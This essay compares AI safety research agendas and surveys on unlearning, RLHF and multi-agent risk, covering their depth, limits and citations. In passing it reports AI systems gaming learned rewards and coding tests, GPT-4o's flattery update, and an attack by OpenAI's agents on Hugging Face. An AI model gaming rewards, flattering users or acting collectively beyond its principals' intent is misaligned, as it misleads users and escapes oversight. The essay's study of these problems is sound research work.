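Field-wide surveys commonly cover these subjects briefly, and the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues is unusual for how much it includes. The longest passage in the table would fill about a page, while the 2024 survey has four pages on multi-agent safety. The dedicated papers would have looked much deeper if compared with any of these three texts instead. Unlearning is an exception, since the 2026 edition has about as many words on it as the 2024 survey's two paragraphs.

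The 2021 survey could not cite the four main papers because it came out before them. The "mistake" in the table is in the reference list of the 2025 edition. The edition's item on unlearning cites "Barez", but the reference under that label is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, which is also listed under its own label. Fazl Barez contributed to the edition, so the intended source was probably the unlearning paper. Both editions cite the 2024 survey for the difficulty of filtering training data, but not in their passages on the three subjects.

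### Good ideas in very few words

Hendrycks and colleagues cover unlearning in four sentences, with no citations. They suggest training methods that keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability, and ways of making it forget one it already has. The first suggestion anticipates the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested in 2025, and it came three years before the 2024 survey made a similar suggestion in half a sentence.

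They also warn that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is "truly absent and not merely obfuscated". Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 experiment to answer this question for facts. The survey passage scores only 1 because it names no measure and no earlier work, but it describes the problem that later research on unlearning repeatedly encountered. A passage with a low score can therefore contain a good idea, though a reader in 2021 could not have known which of the survey's many brief suggestions would matter.

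In the same part of the survey, Hendrycks and colleagues propose planting hidden functions in a model to check whether detection methods find them. This is sensible, but planted knowledge may behave differently from knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays did.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to RLHF in a passage on *proxy gaming*, a broader term for reward hacking. They compare a model that exploits errors in a learned reward to an attacker who looks for images that fool an image classifier. In symbols, the learned reward is

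$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + e(y),$$

where $r(y)$ is the true value of output $y$ and $e(y)$ is the error. If several outputs are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error in its favour.

The problem grows with the number of outputs searched. For example, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring output has an average error of about 1.5 when there are ten outputs, 2.5 when there are 100 and 3.2 when there are 1,000. A reward model accurate enough to rank a few answers may therefore be too inaccurate for training, where the search is much larger. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making learned rewards robust to this kind of search and testing them regularly for loopholes. Casper and colleagues later listed the same weakness as a fundamental problem of RLHF.

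The 2021 survey has one sentence on multi-agent risk, noting that using machine learning to help cooperation may become a research area. But its chapter on robustness also describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the crash as a rare event that an AI system must be able to withstand, which leads to research on making individual systems more robust. Hammond and colleagues would classify such a loop under destabilising dynamics, which leads to research on how the systems affect each other.

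### The effect of the organising scheme

A possible exception to the rule that surveys treat RLHF briefly is *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues. It divides the field into two halves. *Forward alignment* means training systems to be aligned, and *backward alignment* means checking whether they are and governing them accordingly. Each half has two parts:

- forward alignment consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, where a system meets situations unlike those it trained on
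- backward alignment consists of assurance and governance

Learning from feedback, the family of methods that includes RLHF, is thus one of four pillars. If a 100-page survey divided its space equally among the four pillars, feedback would get 25 pages. If it divided the space equally among 18 challenges, each would get between five and six pages, and RLHF doesn't have a challenge to itself in the 2024 survey. Neither unlearning nor multi-agent risk is a pillar, so neither would get a quarter of the space under the four-pillar division.

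The scheme shows how important a subject is to a survey's plan, but not how precise the survey's questions are or what evidence the survey gives. It therefore gives more reason to expect a long treatment of RLHF than a deep one.

The Singapore editions have no place for RLHF in their scheme, which organises AI development like a classic engineering project in which people specify what a system should do, build it, and then verify that it does so. RLHF combines the first two steps, because the raters' judgements serve as both the specification and the training signal. The editions discuss its problems mostly under specification, so their 500 words on problems with human approval contain little about RLHF as a method. They explain that rewarding approval can teach a chatbot to flatter, but not that raters compare answers or that a reward model learns from the comparisons.

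Both editions describe the most dangerous systems as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and propose limiting any of the three. Unlearning counts as a way to limit generality. The 2025 edition gives it one item in a list of three, which leaves no room to explain how it works, but the list has the advantage of putting unlearning next to quite different remedies. The 2026 edition points out that many tasks, such as summarising a text, don't need the most intelligent model. Someone worried about a model's dangerous knowledge might therefore do better to choose a weaker model than to try to remove that knowledge from a strong one.

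A subject can have its own heading and still get little space. The 2025 edition gave model editing a numbered section of only 88 words, and the 2026 edition dropped the section.

### Are updated surveys more current?

A survey that its writers revise every year could compensate for its lack of depth by being more current. This can be tested with one recent development on each subject.

For unlearning, the new development is data filtering. The 2025 edition reports only that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes worsens it, and it calls for better ways of selecting data. The 2026 edition describes data selection as a state-of-the-art way to make models resist harmful changes. It cites O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied after pretraining did. The unlearning paper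 by Barez and colleagues came out too early to include this finding. Casper is an author of the filtering study and a lead writer of the 2026 edition, which probably helped the study get in, but the result merits inclusion. The edition also notes that the kinds of capability for which filtering works are still unknown.

The editions differ on how long defences last. In the 2025 edition, harmful training could often undo the best protections against tampering within dozens of steps. In the 2026 edition, the best unlearning methods withstood several hundred steps of such training. The figures are not directly comparable as a measure of progress, because the first is for protections against tampering in general and the second is for unlearning methods designed to resist it.

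The 2026 edition does not include the argument that a model could rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge. It does mention a related problem, that people can split a harmful task into harmless parts, but this concerns how people use a model rather than what the model can work out for itself.

On RLHF, the 2026 edition is more current than the 2023 RLHF paper because it mentions the GPT-4o update that made the model's responses more flattering. OpenAI released the update one day before the 2025 conference and began withdrawing it two days after the conference. The 2025 edition, dated 8 May, explains how training on approval can produce flattery but doesn't mention the update.

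It uses the case to show that tests only give a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. That is true in general. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, then a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it with probability

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90\%.$$

But GPT-4o's flattery was not this rare, since some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something was wrong. The RLHF paper's warning about using human approval for both training and evaluation explains the failure better.

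The edition also overstates the harm in its section on specification, which says that such behaviour "has led to psychosis, mental health crises in users, and even suicide". The section on risk assessment is more careful. It describes LLMs as having been involved in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, and involvement is much easier to establish than cause.

The main text of the 2026 edition does not discuss the biggest recent change in training methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The update also removed a useful paragraph from the 2025 edition on people's changing and contradictory preferences, which cited the RLHF paper. A single sentence replaced it and cites newer work instead.

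On multi-agent risk, the 2026 edition describes agents already in use, such as those that interact on Moltbook, a social media site built by AI. A new section on interaction between agents adopts the division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion from the multi-agent report by Hammond and colleagues. The edition adds that methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning had still not been applied to the most advanced systems, a gap that Hammond and colleagues had described in early 2025.

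The edition, dated July 2026, does not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that month, and its new section would not have helped readers much in predicting it. The section separates teams of agents that serve one user or goal from agents with competing interests. For teams, its goals are safe delegation, reliable communication and protection against failures that spread from one agent to another. It lists unwanted collusion only for agents with competing interests. OpenAI's agents all worked for one company, but nobody had meant them to work as a team, and they caused trouble partly because they communicated and delegated so well.

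The 2026 edition covers all three subjects in less depth than the dedicated papers, but it is more current on at least one point in each. It is more up to date on incidents than on training methods, perhaps because incidents are the reason governments and companies attend such a conference.

### When a research question is not what the reader needs

The specificity score works well for a reader looking for a research project but less well for official reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) continues a series of government-backed reports. The 2026 Singapore edition calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to that work, so the Singapore text is the main place for research priorities. Casper is again an author of the International Report, as is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2024 survey and the multi-agent report.

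The Singapore editions take the idea of the *evidence dilemma* from the series. A government that acts early on a new risk may spend money on useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for clear evidence may be unprepared. This describes a real choice that officials face, but it would score 0 because it names no method, measure, result or earlier study. Adding those would turn it into a research project but might not make it more useful to an official.

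The Singapore editions also cover what competing companies and countries could share without harming their own interests, which is outside the scope of the dedicated papers. They call these cases "areas of mutual interest". The 2026 edition includes filters that remove material on biological weapons from training data, because the filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having the material. It also includes common standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate, because these only work if most of the industry adopts them. Being easy to agree on does not raise either proposal's score on the specificity scale.

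A guide, also added in 2026, sorts research by the harm it could prevent. Unlearning appears under biological and chemical security, child safety (as a way to remove a model's ability to produce fake nude images) and the safety of models that anyone can download. Flattery appears under mental health, and tests of several agents working together appear under the use of agents in the economy. An official responsible for child safety can find the relevant work without knowing the word "unlearning".

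The guide describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature. The main obstacle is that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted existing tools, although making safeguards that survive later changes to a model is still a research problem. Precise questions about new detection methods would score well here but still direct a government's attention to the wrong problem.

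## What the papers and their reviewers say about their limits

A paper on open problems can describe two kinds of limit. A *limit of the method* is something the technique can't do, as when unlearning fails to remove knowledge permanently. A *limit of the paper* is something the paper leaves out or covers from only one side. A paper can discuss the method's limits at length and include almost nothing about its own.

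Barez and colleagues devote nearly all of the conclusion of their unlearning paper to what unlearning can't do, but the January 2025 version has no section on the paper's own limitations. The only subject they explicitly set aside is privacy, which they leave to earlier surveys. The survey by Anwar and colleagues has a limitations section of about 540 words, and the multi-agent report by Hammond and colleagues has a scope section of about 350, not counting references in brackets. Casper and colleagues comment on their own RLHF paper mostly in the introduction and in a footnote where they call the line between tractable and fundamental problems soft.

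### What the authors left out on purpose

Anwar and colleagues cover only LLMs, leaving out image generators, AI models for biology, recommender systems and robots. They ask other researchers to compile similar lists for those. This limit affects multi-agent risk more than the other two subjects, because several of the best-documented cases in the report by Hammond and colleagues involve no LLM, including the German petrol prices and the Flash Crash of 2010. It partly explains why the survey lacks numbers on groups of agents.

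In the survey's limitations section, Anwar and colleagues list cooperative AI among the research directions they intentionally omitted, but questions 55, 56 and 62 are all about getting LLM agents to cooperate. A reader who checked the limitations first might wrongly skip those questions.

The survey defines safety and alignment more narrowly than its contents would suggest. It calls a system safe to the extent that the system is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, so intentional harm doesn't count. Read strictly, this rules out the main safety use of unlearning, because someone who makes a chemical weapon with a model's help intends the harm. The survey defines alignment by what the developer intends, so a model that serves its developer at its users' expense can still be aligned. Representing a diverse society, which Casper and colleagues list as a fundamental problem of RLHF, would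 then not be an alignment problem. The survey nevertheless covers both topics, with one challenge on misuse and another on whose values to build into LLMs.

Anwar and colleagues also admit that putting social questions in a separate chapter hides their connections to the technical ones. For example, the survey covers the faults of RLHF's human raters in chapter 3 and the choice of values in chapter 4, although a company that hires raters and writes their instructions makes decisions about both.

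Hammond and colleagues keep to a technical view, partly because of their own expertise, and write that they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of groups of agents. These benefits include help for people who want to cooperate, and systems that keep working when one part fails. Someone working on remedies needs to know about them because, for example, strict limits on communication between agents might prevent useful cooperation as well as collusion. The report gives little idea of how much would be lost.

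The multi-agent report is also mainly meant to explain how risks arise, and it describes an earlier agenda by Clifton (2020) as putting research directions first instead. Part of the survey's small lead in specificity may come from the survey and the report having different purposes, so the scores are a little unfair to the report.

### Leaving out speculative problems

Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges that were unambiguous (which they explain as "not speculative"), ready for research, and highly relevant to harms from current and forthcoming LLMs. They refer readers to other papers for speculative challenges. Announcing the survey on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, David Krueger and Usman Anwar add that it does not focus on existential safety, meaning the prevention of threats to humanity's survival.

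These criteria make sense for newcomers, who need problems they can start on. But people often dispute a risk until it has caused harm, so a list of undisputed problems will tend to lag behind events. Hammond and colleagues also prefer risks supported by real examples or experiments, but they were less strict. They kept a heading for emergent agency although they knew of no example among advanced AI agents, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was later a plausible example.

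The unlearning paper, by contrast, has so little direct evidence for its central argument, about rebuilding dangerous capabilities, that the argument would probably not have met the survey's standard. This may be one reason the survey has no equivalent.

The survey may not apply that standard evenly. Krueger and Anwar wrote in their 2024 post that the evidence for terrorists using the LLMs of that time to build weapons of mass destruction was "very limited in quantity and quality". Yet the survey has a subsection on hazardous biology and chemistry. Krueger also advised on the unlearning paper, which gives such weapons as a main reason for removing knowledge from models. In that paper, Barez and colleagues write that models "may pose serious real-world risks" of this kind, but they don't discuss how strong the evidence is.

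### How the lists age

Casper and colleagues expected later developments to supersede some of their technical claims. Anwar and colleagues wrote that progress in LLMs might solve or sidestep a problem, change its form so that the suggested research is out of date, or create new problems and make old ones more urgent.

All three have happened since. In mathematics, programs that check answers have avoided the faults of human raters. Reward hacking now includes cheating on coding tests as well as pleasing raters. The attack on Hugging Face made isolating agents from one another an urgent problem. The warning is accurate, but it applies to the whole list and doesn't help a reader guess which questions will last.

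Barez and colleagues give no such warning. They call the limits they describe "inherent" and "fundamental", which suggests that they don't expect better unlearning methods to overcome them. That is a strong claim about a subject in which, they say, some research is still at an early stage.

### Peer review and readers' comments

Two of the four texts, the survey by Anwar and colleagues and the RLHF paper by Casper and colleagues, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. These criteria suit experiments better than lists of open problems, because a reviewer can check whether a cited study's findings are reported accurately, but no evidence in the paper could show that the list is complete or contains the right problems.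 Acceptance is therefore better evidence for the individual claims than for the choice of problems.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond's own organisation, published the multi-agent report. The January 2025 version of the unlearning paper lists no journal or conference.

The authors did get outside advice. Anwar and colleagues thank ten people for comments on the idea and the first outlines, when the choice of topics was still open, but don't say what changed as a result. One of the ten, Robert Kirk, later co-wrote the unlearning paper, and another, Nicholas Carlini, had co-written the 2021 survey *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Barez and colleagues thank Yoshua Bengio, an author of the 2024 survey, and Xander Davies, a lead author of the RLHF paper. These people know the field well, but someone outside it might have been more likely to notice a whole subject that they overlook.

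In their LessWrong post *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the RLHF paper's authors describe it as a survey of more than 250 papers. One reader replied that it was still missing several key citations, and listed some of their own work along with recent papers on finetuning. The authors thanked the reader and promised to consider adding each of them. It is hard to say whether the reader was right. If a survey states its rule for including papers, anyone can check whether a missing one should be there. Without a rule, the authors can only judge each suggestion as it arrives, which gives an advantage to people who write in.

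A reader of the post by Krueger and Anwar objected to how the survey frames one of its challenges, the trade-off between safety and performance. The phrase suggests that developers already know how to make a system safe and only need to accept worse performance. In symbols, let $r(p)$ be the true risk of a system with performance $p$, and let $b(p)$ be the part of the risk that researchers know about, so that

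$$b(p) \le r(p).$$

Giving up performance may reduce the lower bound on risk, $b(p)$, while the risk itself, $r(p)$, stays high. A reader therefore proposed describing the trade-off as one between performance and a lower bound on risk. The reader didn't think the wording mattered for near-term LLM safety, but worried about its effect on people in governance, most of whom would never read the papers and their caveats.

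The objection also applies to this challenge's question 65, on selectively ignorant LLMs. Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology reduces a known risk but does nothing about dangerous domains that nobody has listed.

### What none of the papers explains

The last column of this table counts authors who list Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta as an affiliation. None of the four texts has an author who lists OpenAI.

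| Text | Literature search | Ranking of problems | Criteria for choosing topics | Authors at large AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Not described | None | Three, stated in the introduction | 0 of 42 |
| Casper and colleagues | Not described | None, but labels for tractability | None | 0 of 32 |
| Barez and colleagues | Not described | None | None | 0 of 19 |
| Hammond and colleagues | Not described | None | Some, in the scope section | 9 of 44 |

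The missing search methods make it hard to tell how complete a list is. When two groups search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose list A has $n_A$ items, list B has $n_B$, and they share $m$. List B then contains the fraction $m/n_A$ of A's items. If it contains the same fraction of everything there is to find, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}.$$

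Anwar and colleagues list five criteria for good unlearning. Barez and colleagues also list five, and four are on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 25/4, or about six, criteria in total. The two lists together contain six, but this match doesn't show that they are complete. The estimate assumes independent searches, and the two papers share a source and several authors, so their lists would overlap even if both had missed many criteria. With only two criteria in common, the estimate would have been twelve or thirteen.

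A student can get around this by searching for recent work on a problem before choosing it. The lack of a ranking is harder to make up for. Anwar and colleagues call all 18 challenges foundational, which doesn't help a student decide where to start. Hammond and colleagues have a better reason for not ranking, since they write that researchers still need new methods to find out how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are.

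The forum post by Krueger and Anwar gives some of the guidance that the survey lacks. They think too many researchers work on a few subjects, including scalable oversight and jailbreaks. They consider the removal of unknown harmful capabilities (question 84) and data poisoning (question 127) highly neglected. They list pretraining that blocks harmful tasks (question 76) among the neglected work that could have a large effect. They also expect easy progress in finding out which older methods for groups of agents work for LLMs (question 62). The post doesn't mention the question numbers, but its topics closely match these questions. Three of the four questions scored only 2 for specificity, so the post gives a student a reason to choose them but little help in getting started.

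Krueger and Anwar warn that their post may not reflect the views of the survey's other authors. The survey may have no ranking because all 42 authors would have had to agree on one.

The priorities Barez and colleagues set in their conclusion fit awkwardly with their list of open problems. They recommend finding specific cases where unlearning works for removing data, and developing other approaches for controlling capabilities. But several of the problems in their section 4 are about making unlearning better at controlling capabilities. A student who read only that section could spend years on a use of unlearning that they advise against relying on.

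None of the four texts explains how its authors came together, though who they are probably affects what they include. Casper and colleagues list no large AI developer among their affiliations, so their list was unlikely to include a flaw of RLHF that only a team at such a company had noticed. Anwar and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety agendas for mainly following the directions each company favours. Their own survey partly responds to the view that useful machine learning research has become too expensive for universities, which gives them a reason to favour problems a university group can afford, though they include some costly ones, such as changes to pretraining. A university student loses little from this preference, but a researcher with a company's computing power may not find the problems best suited to them.

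## How later work cites and uses the papers

A student could also choose a problem by using citations to see which ones other researchers have taken up, but this comparison has little citation evidence. It gives no citation counts because it has no reliable ones for the four texts from a single scholarly index. It also has no proper sample of citing papers, only one piece of original research that cites the RLHF paper and the citations already described. These examples show how hard citations are to interpret, but not how researchers usually use the four texts.

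### Why totals mislead

The texts differ in age, and some exist under more than one name.

| Text | First posted | Age in October 2026 | Other records or names |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF paper | July 2023 | 38 months | Journal article; conference poster |
| Survey | April 2024 | 30 months | Journal article |
| Unlearning paper | January 2025 | 21 months | None known |
| Multi-agent report | February 2025 | 20 months | "Hammond et al., 2024"; "2025 technical report" |

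Dividing each total by the text's age seems like a fair correction, but it introduces a new bias if the field is growing. Suppose that the number of papers that might cite a text doubles every year, and that each of them is equally likely to cite any of the four. If a text now gets $R$ citations a month and is $A$ years old, its average over its whole life is

$$\bar{R} = R\,\frac{1 - 2^{-A}}{A \ln 2}$$

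citations a month. This is about $0.40R$ for the RLHF paper and $0.59R$ for the multi-agent report. The report's monthly average is 46 percent higher, while the RLHF paper's total is 30 percent higher, although the example assumes that researchers find both equally worth citing. Real texts also get few citations in their first months, because other researchers need time to write and publish, and that lowers the average of the newer ones.

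The subjects also differ in size. RLHF is a standard part of training LLMs, so papers on many other topics mention it in their introductions and can cite a paper on its flaws there. Writers can also cite other general references on a subject instead of the dedicated paper. For example, Stephen Casper co-wrote both the unlearning paper and *Rethinking machine unlearning for large language models* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and someone who needs a reference for the general state of unlearning could cite either.

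For the survey, the main difficulty is its 18 challenges. If its citations were spread evenly over them, it would need 18 times as many as the multi-agent report to be cited equally often for groups of agents. Reading a few of its citations at random wouldn't help much. With one in 18 about groups of agents, the chance that 20 random citations include none of them is

$$\left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{20} \approx 32\%.$$

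It would be better to start from recent papers on each subject and check which of the texts they cite, and for what.

Indexes also introduce errors. The Rankless profile *Stephen Casper*, built on data from the scholarly index OpenAlex, combines the AI researcher with a historian of medicine of the same name. Its 47 papers include both the unlearning paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and *The punch-drunk boxer and the battered wife*. This mistake distorts an author's total but not the citation count for any one paper.

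The profile also has two entries for *The AI Risk Repository*, with 2 and 14 citations, so anyone who found only the first would miss most of them. Citations of the RLHF paper by Casper and colleagues could be split in the same way, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, lists it as a 2025 poster with Javier Rando's name first and Casper's near the end. A researcher who copied the reference from that page might cite it as "Rando et al., 2025".

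The profile also lists 860 citations, 260 of them "indexed". Rankless counts a citation as indexed only if the citing paper has been cited. This rule may exclude papers nobody reads, but it also excludes papers too new to have been cited. The unlearning paper and the multi-agent report would probably lose the most, because more of their citations come from recent work.

Longterm Wiki lists the multi-agent report under a description, *2025 technical report*, instead of its title. The entry gives a citation total without the index it came from or the date of the count. It marks about one citation in 16 as "influential" but doesn't define the term. If "influential" means that the citing paper made substantial use of the report, most of the other citations may be passing mentions, but readers can't check this from the entry.

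### One citation in context

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on comparisons between answers, without first fitting a reward model. In the usual version, developers collect all the comparisons before training starts. In the *on-policy* version, training proceeds in rounds:

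1. The current model writes pairs of answers.
2. An annotator, which can be another AI model, picks the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train the model on these choices, and the improved model writes the next pairs.

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on the choices of one AI annotator "can lead to overfitting or degeneracy", citing "Casper et al., 2023" and two papers from 2024. The 2023 citation is most likely to the RLHF paper, though Casper also led another paper that year.

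Kim and colleagues cite the RLHF paper for a named problem, not for general background. The closest match among the paper's 23 problems is overfitting to the reward model, though here the AI annotator takes the reward model's place. It is less clear whether Kim and colleagues also set out to solve the problem.

Their main result concerns how many comparisons training needs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in what the model learns. Let $C$ measure how badly the initial model's answers cover the kinds of answers it should learn to give, so that a larger $C$ means a worse start. Leaving out constant factors, the two versions need

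$$n_{\text{fixed}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. For an error of 0.01, that is $10{,}000\,C$ with data collected in advance and about $4.6\,C$ with the on-policy version. The difference arises because each round moves the model closer to its target. Its next answers are then more like the ones it needs to learn about, and comparisons between them are more informative.

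The proof assumes that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a single true reward function behind them. This rules out annotators with a consistent bias, such as a taste for long answers, so the model can't learn to exploit one. The theory therefore assumes away much of the problem for which Kim and colleagues cite the RLHF paper. It also assumes away the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function, which Casper and colleagues call fundamental. Such simplifications are normal in theoretical work, and the result would be much harder to prove without them.

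The experiments are closer to the cited problem than the theory is. Kim and colleagues report that their methods improved steadily from round to round, while existing methods may get worse with more rounds. A reader who gave the experiments more weight could reasonably count the paper as an attempt to solve the problem.

The work of Kim and colleagues is also relevant to the trouble that training on fixed data causes when the model's answers drift away from those in the data. This overlaps with the problem of data shifts on the RLHF paper's list, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues for it. Someone who looked only at their sentence citing the RLHF paper would miss the connection.

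Kim and colleagues cite the RLHF paper together with two other works to support their warning. Without it, the warning would still have had support, and the rest of their argument would have been the same.

### Is anyone citing the survey for these subjects?

The few known citations of the survey suggest that people use it for other things. Hammond and colleagues cite it mostly as work on single systems, and the two Singapore agendas cite it on filtering training data. Filtering is close to unlearning, so the Singapore citations come nearest to citing the survey on one of the three subjects. But agendas and risk reports are themselves a kind of survey, so their citations can't show whether researchers are working on the survey's questions.

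It is also unclear whether any paper cites a survey question by number. A citation of "question 127" would identify the problem, but even Krueger and Anwar left the numbers out of their forum post. A thesis that answered question 127 might also leave out the number, and a search for the number would then miss the thesis.

A better study would draw perhaps 20 papers at random for each subject, all from 2025 or 2026 and all citing the survey, the dedicated paper or both. It would then sort the citations into general background, a named problem, and a problem that the new work tries to solve. Even this would only reveal large differences. If 10 of the 20 citations were background, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent, since

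$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.22.$$

### Talks, summaries and teaching

Some uses of the papers do not appear in citation indexes. The known examples are not a full list, because the search did not cover grant calls, course syllabuses or the research agendas of institutes, which may contain many more. The limited search could also explain why none of the examples involves the unlearning paper.

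Several of the known uses come from the authors or their organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced the multi-agent report, presents it as a foundation for further research and a basis for policymakers. Lewis Hammond gave a keynote about the report at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security, more than a year before it came out. In his abstract, he argued that too little research was under way and said he would end the talk with priorities for future work.

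Authors have sometimes presented or summarised their own papers for other organisations. Usman Anwar presented the survey online for a group that hosts discussions of AI research, and 38 people attended, according to BuzzRobot's *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*. In September 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Casper's own summary of the RLHF paper he wrote with colleagues. These cases show that outsiders thought the papers worth hearing about, but not that anyone started work on a problem the papers stated.

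The independent uses are mostly summaries for people who may never read the originals. For example, *multi agent risks ready not!*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizes the multi-agent report's argument that people underestimate how much the risks of many agents differ from those of one. It attributes the report to the "Cooperative AI Institute" instead of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The firm's readers are unlikely to be machine learning researchers who could work on the report's technical directions, but some may advise companies that want to use agents.

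There is weak evidence that the RLHF paper by Casper and colleagues has been used in teaching. One reader's notes list it among several sources for a study session but don't name the course. The reader thought the paper's technical explanation of RLHF added nothing relevant to the session's earlier sources, then went through its division of problems into steps and its distinction between tractable and fundamental ones. The paper was useful to this reader, at least, for its list of problems rather than as an introduction to RLHF.

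Summaries can also change what a paper seems to be about. The training provider DAIR.AI includes the RLHF paper in its library page *Reinforcement Learning* and credits it with a taxonomy of the many varieties of reward hacking, though reward hacking is just one of the paper's 23 problems. Longterm Wiki wrongly lists "incentive structures" among the multi-agent report's seven risk factors. Hammond and colleagues use incentives to separate the three kinds of failure. Someone who chose a topic from either summary could look for a section that doesn't exist.

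### Guide or convenient reference?

Judging by the little evidence there is, dedicated papers seem to serve more as convenient references for what researchers already believe than as a way of persuading people to work on the problems they list. Kim and colleagues cite the RLHF paper as one of three references for a warning. Gilbert + Tobin cite the multi-agent report for a general claim that the survey had already made in the title of its section 2.6. The report was probably easier to find, because its title names the subject, while the survey makes the claim in only one of its many sections.

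But a paper cited only in passing may still have influenced what researchers chose to work on. A student might find a project in the RLHF paper, spend a year on it, and then cite the paper once in an introduction next to two others. That citation would look the same as Kim and colleagues'. Asking researchers how they chose their projects would be more informative than reading their references, although people don't always remember where an idea came from.

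Another way to look for steering is to compare research on listed problems with research on similar problems that the list leaves out. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the number of papers a year on the listed problems before and after the list came out, and let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be the same for the omitted ones. The relative growth is

$$G = \frac{L_1 / L_0}{U_1 / U_0}.$$

If research on listed problems grew from 20 papers a year to 60 and research on omitted problems grew from 20 to 50, then $G$ is $3/2.5 = 1.2$, so the growth factor for listed problems was 20 percent larger. A value near 1 would suggest that the list made little difference.

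But a high value wouldn't prove that the paper made a difference. Good researchers list problems they expect to become important, and some of these would have attracted more work anyway. The authors may also do much of the later work themselves, in which case the list describes their own plans and may not have persuaded anyone else to work on the problems.

The publication date is also a poor dividing line. Hammond presented the multi-agent report's ideas in 2023, so they could have influenced research that came out before the report did. Outside events can distort the result too. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may lead to much more research on isolating agents from one another, which the report doesn't list as an open problem. That would raise $U_1$ and make the report look less influential than it was.

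On its page, DAIR.AI calls the RLHF paper's argument for approaches beyond RLHF a "precursor to DPO and related methods". The paper may have encouraged later work on such methods, but it can't have led to DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, two months before the RLHF paper appeared.

The papers have most clearly influenced how people divide up a subject. The 2026 Singapore agenda adopted the multi-agent report's three kinds of failure, and the learner's notes repeat the RLHF paper's steps and labels. A classification can affect what researchers look for even if no one takes up a particular question from the paper. It can also spread a paper's mistakes. A reader who learns the RLHF paper's labels from a summary probably won't see its appendix, where Casper and colleagues admit that five of them are marginal.
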